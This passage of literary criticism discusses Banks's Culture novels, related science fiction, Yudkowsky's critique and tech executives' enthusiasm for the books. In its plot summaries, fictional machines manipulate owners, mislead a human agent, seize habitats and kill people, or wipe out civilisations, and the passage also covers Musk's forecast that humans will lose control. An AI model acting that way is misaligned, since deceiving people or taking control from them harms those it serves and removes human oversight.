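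In Stross's *Singularity Sky*, the Eschaton demands only that people obey its ban on time travel. The New Republic is a repressive state that keeps its colony, Rochard's World, technologically backward. HiLobrow's *Diamond Age 75 (72)* (2020) describes how the Festival, a travelling civilisation of uploaded minds, arrives there and trades advanced technology for information and entertainment. The New Republic sends a fleet that is meant to use time travel to get there early, but an engineer aboard, secretly working for the Eschaton, sabotages the attempt.

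The Eschaton therefore needs a few human agents, as Special Circumstances does, but it uses them to protect itself. It leaves people to make nearly all their own choices, including whether to oppress one another. Contact would probably have tried to reform the New Republic long before.

Stross's *Accelerando* (2005) leaves people much less to do. The machines that take over are partly descended from automated companies and financial instruments. They trade in a system called Economics 2.0, which is too complicated for an ordinary human mind. People can take part only by altering themselves so drastically that little of the original person would be left. The posthumans gradually take the inner planets apart to make more computers, while the remaining humans retreat to the area around Saturn and later have to leave the solar system.

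These machines outbid people for matter and energy. They don't hate people, but they have no particular reason to leave them a share. The Culture avoids this partly because it has no money, but mostly because the Minds want humans around. In *Accelerando*, the superhuman machine that stays closest to the family is Aineko, a robot cat that begins as a toy and manipulates its owners for most of the book.

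### Reynolds's machines

Alastair Reynolds's machines seldom look after people. In *Revelation Space* (2000), an archaeologist investigates why an alien species died out nearly a million years ago, just as it was learning to travel in space. The species was killed by the Inhibitors, machines that leave devices around the galaxy to detect civilisations that begin to spread between the stars, and then destroy those civilisations. The archaeologist's curiosity eventually leads him to one of the devices.

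*Redemption Ark* (2002) reveals that the Inhibitors are trying to help life survive our galaxy's collision with another in about three billion years. They consider this purpose good, and they destroy star-travelling species because those species would get in the way. This is the danger of Asimov's Zeroth Law on a much larger scale. People can avoid destruction only by staying at home, hiding or fighting back.

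*The Prefect* (2007) is set among ten thousand space habitats whose citizens vote on everything, many times a day. A small police force protects the voting system. Aurora, a human mind who survived an early experiment in copying people into computers, foresees a disaster and starts seizing habitats. She wins over a senior police officer who believes people would be safer under her rule, but her machines begin killing the people in the habitats she takes.

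Aurora's only match is the Clockmaker, which builds beautiful clocks and deadly traps. It once fixed a device to the neck of the woman who now runs the police, and the device has kept her from sleeping or letting anyone near her for eleven years. The police free the Clockmaker to fight Aurora, and human democracy survives for now because the two minds are busy with each other.

Aurora and the Clockmaker both began as copies of human minds. Vinge had suggested in his essay that a creature built from scratch might be kinder than an improved human, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. The two characters fit that suspicion well, and so does their contrast with the Minds, whom other machines design.

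Six million years from now, the Machine People of *House of Suns* (2008) are one civilisation among many. They neither rule nor exterminate humans, whose societies manage their own affairs. The novel's great crime was committed by people, who wiped out an earlier race of machines and then erased their own memory of it. Two of the Machine People want revenge, but another, Hesperus, risks himself to protect his human friends. Of all these books, this one gives people the most equal place beside the machines, partly because the machines have their own lives to lead.

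### Passengers, pets and parasites

Banks published his first Culture novel six years before Vinge's essay. He dealt with the runaway by putting it in the Culture's past. All the novels are set thousands of years after the Culture's founding, when it is in what he described to Roberts as a "stable, cruise-phase, mature-technology state". There is still some progress, but not so fast that anyone expects next year to be incomprehensible.

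He also decided that people would experiment with adding machinery to their bodies, copying themselves into computers and living in strange shapes, then mostly go back to being recognisably human. He told Conyers that purpose-built machines would always be better at the exotic things, so humans may as well not compete. In his view machines can do everything better than humans "except be human (and, arguably, have fun)". He admitted that this was a convenient way to stop the stories from dating.

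Many of those who want to go further Sublime. Clute notes that Banks, like Vinge, wrote about civilisations that transcend, but took a more negative view of transcendence. The people in the middle of Vinge's galaxy are mostly on their way up, or hope to be, whereas the Culture has chosen to stay in the middle.

Banks told Conyers that the Minds regard humans as somewhere between "passengers, pets and parasites", although humans also give them something to do. None of the three words describes a partner. Passengers at least choose where to go, and parasites live at someone else's expense. Pets may be the best comparison, since people get real companionship from animals that contribute nothing financially. But humans in the Culture can vote, and unlike pets, they might mind being described this way.

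### The extra lion

In his 2008 essay *Amputation of Destiny*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of superhuman AI, compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia. In Lewis's story, the great lion Aslan defeats a witch, and the four children who are supposed to be the heroes contribute little. Yudkowsky thinks the Culture has the same problem with its Minds. Even if they are kind and never meddle, they take over the role of main character from people.

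He objects to the Minds deciding the future. He would rather that people grew more intelligent at a comfortable pace, until they were Minds themselves, and then chose what sort of galaxy to make. In the Culture they stay about as clever as they were born, ask a Mind for whatever they want, and die after four hundred years. He proposes either keeping superhuman minds out of people's way or creating people who wouldn't feel overshadowed. He would start with a powerful machine with no feelings, since making a new kind of conscious being can't be undone.

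A reader commenting on the essay points out that, out of six billion people, someone will want to become a Mind as fast as possible and will then overshadow everyone else. Yudkowsky could prevent this only by holding back the ambitious, which would take an important choice away from them. Another reader defends the Minds as protection against human tyrants. They may be, but in protecting people they also take charge of them.

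Banks had thought about the same problem as Yudkowsky, though he didn't mention him when he spoke to Roberts in 2010. Part of his answer was play. People who supervise the Culture's machines enjoy the work as they would a good game. People make art because they like doing it, not to prove how brilliant they are, since they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

In *Look to Windward*, the composer Ziller asks the Orbital's Mind whether it could write a symphony that would pass for one of his. It could, and he wonders why he should bother composing. The Mind replies that people still spend days struggling up mountains, even when they find a party at the top that flew there for a picnic. This is a good answer for symphonies and mountains, where the effort is much of the point. It works less well for a decision about war, where people mainly need to get it right and a Mind's better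 judgment is a strong reason to let it decide.

The other part of Banks's answer was usefulness. *Consider Phlebas* names one desire that the Culture can't satisfy within itself, "the urge not to feel useless", which its humans and machines share. So Contact goes out to help less fortunate civilisations. Banks admitted to Roberts that at its worst this resembles the lady of the manor taking a basket of food to the peasants. But he thought it was better than nothing, and the Culture hadn't made the peasants poor.

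Yudkowsky had already attacked this justification. He argued that life in the Culture needs no excuse if it is good, and that good works won't fix it if it isn't. He also argued that the work would end when there was nobody left to rescue, though the galaxy is unlikely to run out of people in trouble soon. His last objection, that the Minds could meanwhile do the work better and faster, is difficult to answer.

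The novels contain some jobs that a Mind can't easily do. In *The Player of Games*, the Empire of Azad chooses its ruler through a complicated game. The empire treats machines as property and would be unlikely to let one compete, so the Culture sends Gurgeh, who plays brilliantly and helps to bring the empire down. But the Minds chose him, trained him and misled him about what he was doing. Fal 'Ngeestra, in *Consider Phlebas*, has a better claim to be needed. She is one of only a few dozen people, among the Culture's trillions, who can predict events as well as a Mind can, and the Minds ask for her advice on the war.

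## The Culture in later fiction and in the technology industry

Ken MacLeod, a school friend of Banks, told Liptak in *Capturing space opera's moral high ground* that Banks used to joke about wanting to capture the moral high ground of space opera for the Left. MacLeod explained that Banks disliked stories that projected present-day empires, armies and companies into the far future, because they quietly endorsed those institutions. When Banks died, Spufford (2013), in *Iain M Banks' Universe*, called him "a changer of the landscape of imagination". Banks influenced other novelists as well as several of the richest businessmen in the world.

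### Debts and resemblances

Some writers have acknowledged Banks's influence. According to HILOBROW's *Diamond Age 75 (12)*, the novelist Charlie Jane Anders credits *Consider Phlebas* with bringing her back to science fiction and making her want to write it. Raven calls Banks a huge influence on his decision to write. In these remarks, neither writer explains what they took from the Minds.

MacLeod was close to Banks and read his drafts. When Banks first described the Culture, MacLeod told him it was communism, in Marx's sense of abundance without classes, money or a state. Banks came to agree, though MacLeod doubts this changed anything in the books. Near the end of his life, Banks hoped MacLeod would write a Culture novel from his notes, about someone who stores memories in ammunition and loses part of himself with every shot. Banks died before he could leave even an outline.

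In MacLeod's own novel *The Cassini Division* (1998), people across the solar system live without money or a state, but no Minds look after them. Superhuman machines occupy Jupiter, and the heroine, who considers them unfeeling programs, wants to destroy them. MacLeod drops the Culture's trust in machines but keeps its economy, though he may have drawn that more from Marx than from Banks.

Other writers' novels resemble Banks's, though the books alone don't establish his influence. In Neal Asher's Polity novels, which began with *Gridlinked* (2001), AIs have taken over from human governments with very little bloodshed. An AI called Earth Central rules, and its human agent, Ian Cormac, does work like that of the Culture's Special Circumstances. But the Polity has money, police and harsh punishments, and armed separatists fight to get rid of the AIs. Its AIs also govern openly, unlike the Culture's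 Minds, which run nearly everything in a society that claims to have no government.

Ann Leckie's *Ancillary Justice* (2013) has a thinking ship that, unlike Banks's Minds, serves a conquering empire. Its narrator, Breq, is all that remains of a warship whose AI once controlled thousands of human bodies taken from conquered peoples. The ship has feelings and favourites among its officers, much as a Mind might. But the empire's ruler can override its will, forcing it to obey like one of Asimov's robots, and makes it shoot an officer it loves. The story follows its revenge. The use of a thinking ship doesn't by itself prove that Banks influenced Leckie, since Anne McCaffrey's *The Ship Who Sang* (1969), which predates the Culture, already had a ship run by a woman's brain.

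Alastair Reynolds and Charles Stross wrote their novels when the Culture was already well known. MacLeod names Stross as a central figure in a loose circle of Edinburgh science fiction writers, which makes it very likely that Stross and Banks read each other. Reynolds's voting habitats in *The Prefect* look rather like Culture habitats without a Mind. None of this shows that either writer took his machines from Banks, and their machines are very different from the Minds.

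### Ship names, an implant and a television series

The technology industry's borrowings from the Culture are easier to trace than later fiction's. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, lands its boosters on uncrewed platforms at sea. Two are called *Just Read the Instructions* and *Of Course I Still Love You*, after ships in *The Player of Games*. A third, *A Shortfall of Gravitas*, alludes to a running joke. According to The New Atlantis, someone from another civilisation apparently complained that such powerful machines shouldn't have such frivolous names, and ships responded with names like *Experiencing a Significant Gravitas Shortfall*. In the books, a ship chooses its own name, a small sign that it belongs to nobody, whereas SpaceX chose the names of its platforms.

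Musk also took the term "neural lace" from Banks, and by 2016 he was using it for the kind of brain implant that his company Neuralink set out to develop. In the novels, a neural lace is a fine mesh that grows through the brain, connects it to outside systems and can record the whole mind. Musk wanted an implant to help people keep up with AI, which Banks's humans had stopped trying to do thousands of years earlier.

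Banks also imagined neural laces being used to revive the dead and to torture people. In *Surface Detail*, a ship gives a lace to an enslaved woman without explaining what it is, and its recording of her mind lets her live again after her owner murders her. In *Excession*, the mind-reading ship *Grey Area* keeps a neural lace in its museum of torture instruments.

Amazon has tried twice to put the Culture on television. Amazon (2018) announced a series based on *Consider Phlebas*, written by Dennis Kelly. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called Banks "a huge personal favourite". The project collapsed in 2020, and The Wertzone mentions reports that Amazon may not have wanted a second space opera while it was making *The Expanse*. The Estate of Iain Banks has since announced that Amazon MGM Studios is developing a new version of the same novel, with Charles Yu as writer and executive producer.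 The film director Chloé Zhao is also involved. If the series is made, many viewers will first see the Culture from the hostile point of view of Horza, the novel's main character.

### A future without money

In 2018 Musk described himself on Twitter as "a utopian anarchist of the kind best described by Iain Banks". Gizmodo reports that at an event in November 2025 he recommended the Culture books for a sense of "what a probable positive AI future is like", and noted that there is no money in them. He guessed that money would stop mattering in reality too if AI and robots kept improving. Fortune (2025) contrasted these remarks with early evidence that AI was displacing entry-level jobs.

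In a July 2026 interview, reported in The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, Musk predicted that AI may surpass all human intelligence combined within five years and that abundance will make money meaningless within ten. *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a page about the same interview, adds that he expects humans no longer to be in control by then. He compared future work to growing vegetables, which people do for pleasure even though they could buy them in a shop. Similarly, the humans in Banks's Culture work mainly as a hobby.

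Musk's vision is less close to the Culture on ownership. Banks abolished private property along with money, and nobody owns a Mind. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX's stock market listing had taken Musk's fortune past $1.1 trillion, after a gain of about $180 billion in one day. It also reported that he wants humanoid robots to supply 80% of Tesla's value. When the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis remarked that money was losing its value just as Musk became a multi-trillionaire, Musk agreed. But money matters largely because it gives people a claim on what others produce. If robots produced everything, whoever owned them could do without money and still decide what everyone else received.

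Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, admires the books for a different reason. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) collects his comments from social media and interviews. He has called the series "brilliant", "formative" and "the best picture of a post-AGI future", where AGI means AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. In 2020 he said the books showed how the universe might look once humanity had built AI and was living alongside it. Banks's plot differs slightly, since people from Earth don't build the Culture. Its war with the Idirans takes place in our fourteenth century, and when Contact visits Earth in 1977, in *The State of the Art*, it decides to leave us alone. Still, Banks told Roberts that the Culture represented a place we might hope to reach once we had dealt with "all our stupidities", so Hassabis's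 reading is close to his own.

### Amodei and the game of Azad

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the fullest use of a Culture novel in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay describes what might happen if powerful AI goes well, from curing most diseases to strengthening democracy. Near the end, Amodei discusses *The Player of Games* and writes that the Culture is based on "principles not unlike those I've laid out here". In the novel, the Empire of Azad chooses its ruler through a game in which people's strategies reflect their politics. Amodei takes Gurgeh's victory over the emperor to show that the Culture's values can win even at a game designed by a ruthless society.

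Amodei then explains why he thinks those values would win in reality. They are "the sum of a million small decisions that have clear moral force". Most people agree that children shouldn't die of preventable diseases, and from there it is a short step to thinking that all children deserve the same protection. He believes many such steps lead eventually to the rule of law, democracy and Enlightenment values, and that humanity was already heading that way, at least as a statistical tendency. AI "simply offers an opportunity to get us there more quickly". Boucher and McAvan summarise him as saying that the Culture's values win because the Culture uses AI to avoid competition and violence, but in the essay he attributes their success to their moral appeal, which AI only helps to take effect sooner.

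The novel gives this argument less support than Amodei suggests. Gurgeh does play in the Culture's style, with power spread across his pieces instead of concentrated at the top. But Amodei's summary leaves out the Minds, who manoeuvred Gurgeh into playing. Facing defeat, the emperor has the spectators massacred and shoots at Gurgeh rather than give in to the better argument. The drone guarding Gurgeh reflects the shot, which kills the emperor. Gurgeh wins the game by playing according to the Culture's values, but he survives because of its superior technology. Banks also decided who would win, so the story can illustrate Amodei's claim but can't provide evidence for it.

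Amodei's vision also differs from the Culture in its law and economics. He hopes for the rule of law, while the Culture has no laws. He considers the economics a harder problem than meaning, and one of his suggestions is an economy of AI systems that would give people resources according to what the AIs thought worth rewarding. In the Culture, nobody has to earn a share. The two agree more closely on meaning. Amodei doesn't mind that someone else can bike up a mountain faster than he can, and the Mind in *Look to Windward* tells the composer Ziller nearly the same thing.

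Amodei apologised in a footnote for bringing in science fiction. He defended it as "one of our only sources of expansive thought experiments about the future", but regretted that it was so closely tied to one narrow subculture.

### A destination without a route

The three best-known pictures of superhuman machines in this fiction focus attention on different things. Asimov's Three Laws are a safety device, so they lead people to ask what safeguards a builder should put into a machine and whether those will work. Vinge's Singularity is a threshold, so people ask when it will come and whether anyone can predict what comes after it. The Culture, unlike the other two, shows what life might be like long after the dangerous period is over.

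The Culture is useful as a goal, and people may work harder for a future they can picture. But naming it as a goal commits an executive to very little. If a company promised that its robots would obey Asimov's laws, customers could check whether they did, but nobody can check a promise of the Culture until it arrives. Banks said little about how to build such a society, and the Culture's founders, who broke away from companies as well as states, are awkward models for a large company.

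Banks also thought that a good society was possible without advanced technology. He told Roberts that an idealistic utopia needs abundance, but that any people, even hunter-gatherers, can have a practical one by running things for everybody's benefit and reducing suffering as far as they can. He doubted that we would, and suspected that we might have to change our genes first. In Musk's version, abundance solves the political problem, while Banks thought that selfishness could spoil a society at any level of technology.

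Abundance doesn't remove every kind of scarcity in the novels. In *Look to Windward*, so many people want seats at Ziller's concert that they trade favours for tickets, inviting people they can't stand to dinner or even going camping with them, even though anyone could have a perfect simulation at home. In *The Player of Games*, Gurgeh cheats because he badly wants a victory that no Mind can give him.

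The Culture's admirers in the technology industry also tend to leave out that its machines are citizens and can quit. A company that built a Mind and rented out its services would be a slaveholder by the Culture's standards. Hassabis's phrase about living alongside AI comes nearest to acknowledging this, but it leaves open whether people may own an AI.

### The argument over the admirers

In 2010, Roberts told Banks that some critics saw the Culture as the American libertarian ideal. Banks replied that he pretty much despised American libertarianism and couldn't see how the world's problems called for more selfishness, though he accepted that libertarianism might be a progressive force in some circumstances. He asked how anyone could have missed the absence of money and private property in the Culture, which he called "hippy commies with hyper-weapons". His estate won't approve any use of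 his name or work to promote a product, according to the official Iain Banks *FAQs* page.

Tobias Carroll's Literary Hub essay *Elon Musk Just Doesn't Understand the Sci-Fi Visions of Iain M. Banks* (2025) places Musk among the "bad fans", people who love a story and miss its point. Carroll considers this the most charitable reading of Musk's enthusiasm, and isn't certain that Musk has read the books at all. That doubt seems unfair, because in 2019 Musk advised someone to read *The Player of Games* and *Surface Detail* before *Excession*, which is sensible advice and sounds like it came from someone who had read them.

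The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, accepts that Musk has understood Banks but faults him for believing Banks's vision. He finds the contrast between the Culture and its monstrous enemies cartoonish. He also thinks it very unlikely that AI will bring limitless abundance, or that its priorities will match those of so many species. The doubt about priorities is more serious for anyone who uses the books as a forecast, because the Minds owe their kindness to whoever first built AIs.

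Alan Jacobs made a different complaint in The New Atlantis in 2009. He read the Culture as liberalism on the largest possible scale and saw its downside in Special Circumstances, which lets citizens enjoy clean consciences while its agents do unpleasant things to outsiders. He compared the Culture's foreign policy to George W. Bush's attempt to spread democracy by force, and called it "neoconservatism on the greatest imaginable scale".

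His best example is the Chelgrians. Contact secretly backed a movement to end their caste system, and the civil war that followed killed billions. Jacobs wondered why such clever machines hadn't foreseen the war, and suggested that they were much better at managing their own citizens than at predicting anyone else's behavior. Banks told Roberts that even good statistics can't guarantee the right result every time, and that the Culture admits its mistake and intervenes more cautiously afterwards. That is a fair account of how to learn from an error, but it does little to address the Chelgrian deaths.

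Raven uses Jacobs's reading to explain how left-wing fans and free-market technology executives can both hold up the Culture as a model, which had puzzled him for years. He thinks both groups are nearer to the liberal centre, and to each other, than they like to admit. Both like a society where people live as they please and nobody is poor, which fits his explanation. The explanation fits less well with property, which most liberals defend and Banks abolished. Perhaps the two groups can share the books because novels set at the Culture's borders rarely have to show who controls the factories.

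Boucher and McAvan make the most severe case, starting from Stross's complaint that technology billionaires mistake cautionary tales for a road map. The Culture is an odd example of a cautionary tale, since Banks made it the society he would most like to live in. They argue that the books supply a ready-made justification for what the companies already want to do, not that executives are trying to make the novels come true.

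The argument has three steps. First, the industry's leaders expect AI to put many people out of work and later to bring abundance. Second, some of the thinkers they draw on count the value of distant future lives, including digital ones. Boucher and McAvan compare the roughly ten billion people of the mid-twenty-first century with a possible 10<sup>58</sup> digital lives, which is one person for every 10<sup>48</sup> digital lives. Third, the Culture makes the later stage look attractive, and Special Circumstances shows good people breaking their own rules to bring it about. Boucher and McAvan compare this rule-breaking to the German jurist Carl Schmitt's idea that whoever holds real power can suspend the normal rules in an emergency.

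Their evidence is strongest on who likes the books. Besides Musk, Hassabis, Bezos and Amodei, they cite Mark Zuckerberg, who chose *The Player of Games* for his public reading list in 2015. The evidence for Sam Altman is weaker. Their abstract lists Banks among his declared preferences, but the article itself only cites commentators who associate OpenAI's plans with the Culture.

Their argument for a link to Special Circumstances is weaker still. None of the executives they quote mentions it. Their main evidence is that Musk's family office is called Excession, from which they infer that he sees himself as the superior visitor in the novel of that name, manipulating lesser minds for ends only he can see. He may simply have liked the word. They also rely heavily on Curtis Yarvin, an anti-democratic writer popular with some in the industry, without showing that he has read Banks.

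They are more convincing when they say that the novels make rule by machines seem normal. In all ten books, only the Culture's enemies seriously propose taking any power back from the Minds. Musk's forecast that people will soon lose control sounds much less alarming to a reader used to friendly Minds.
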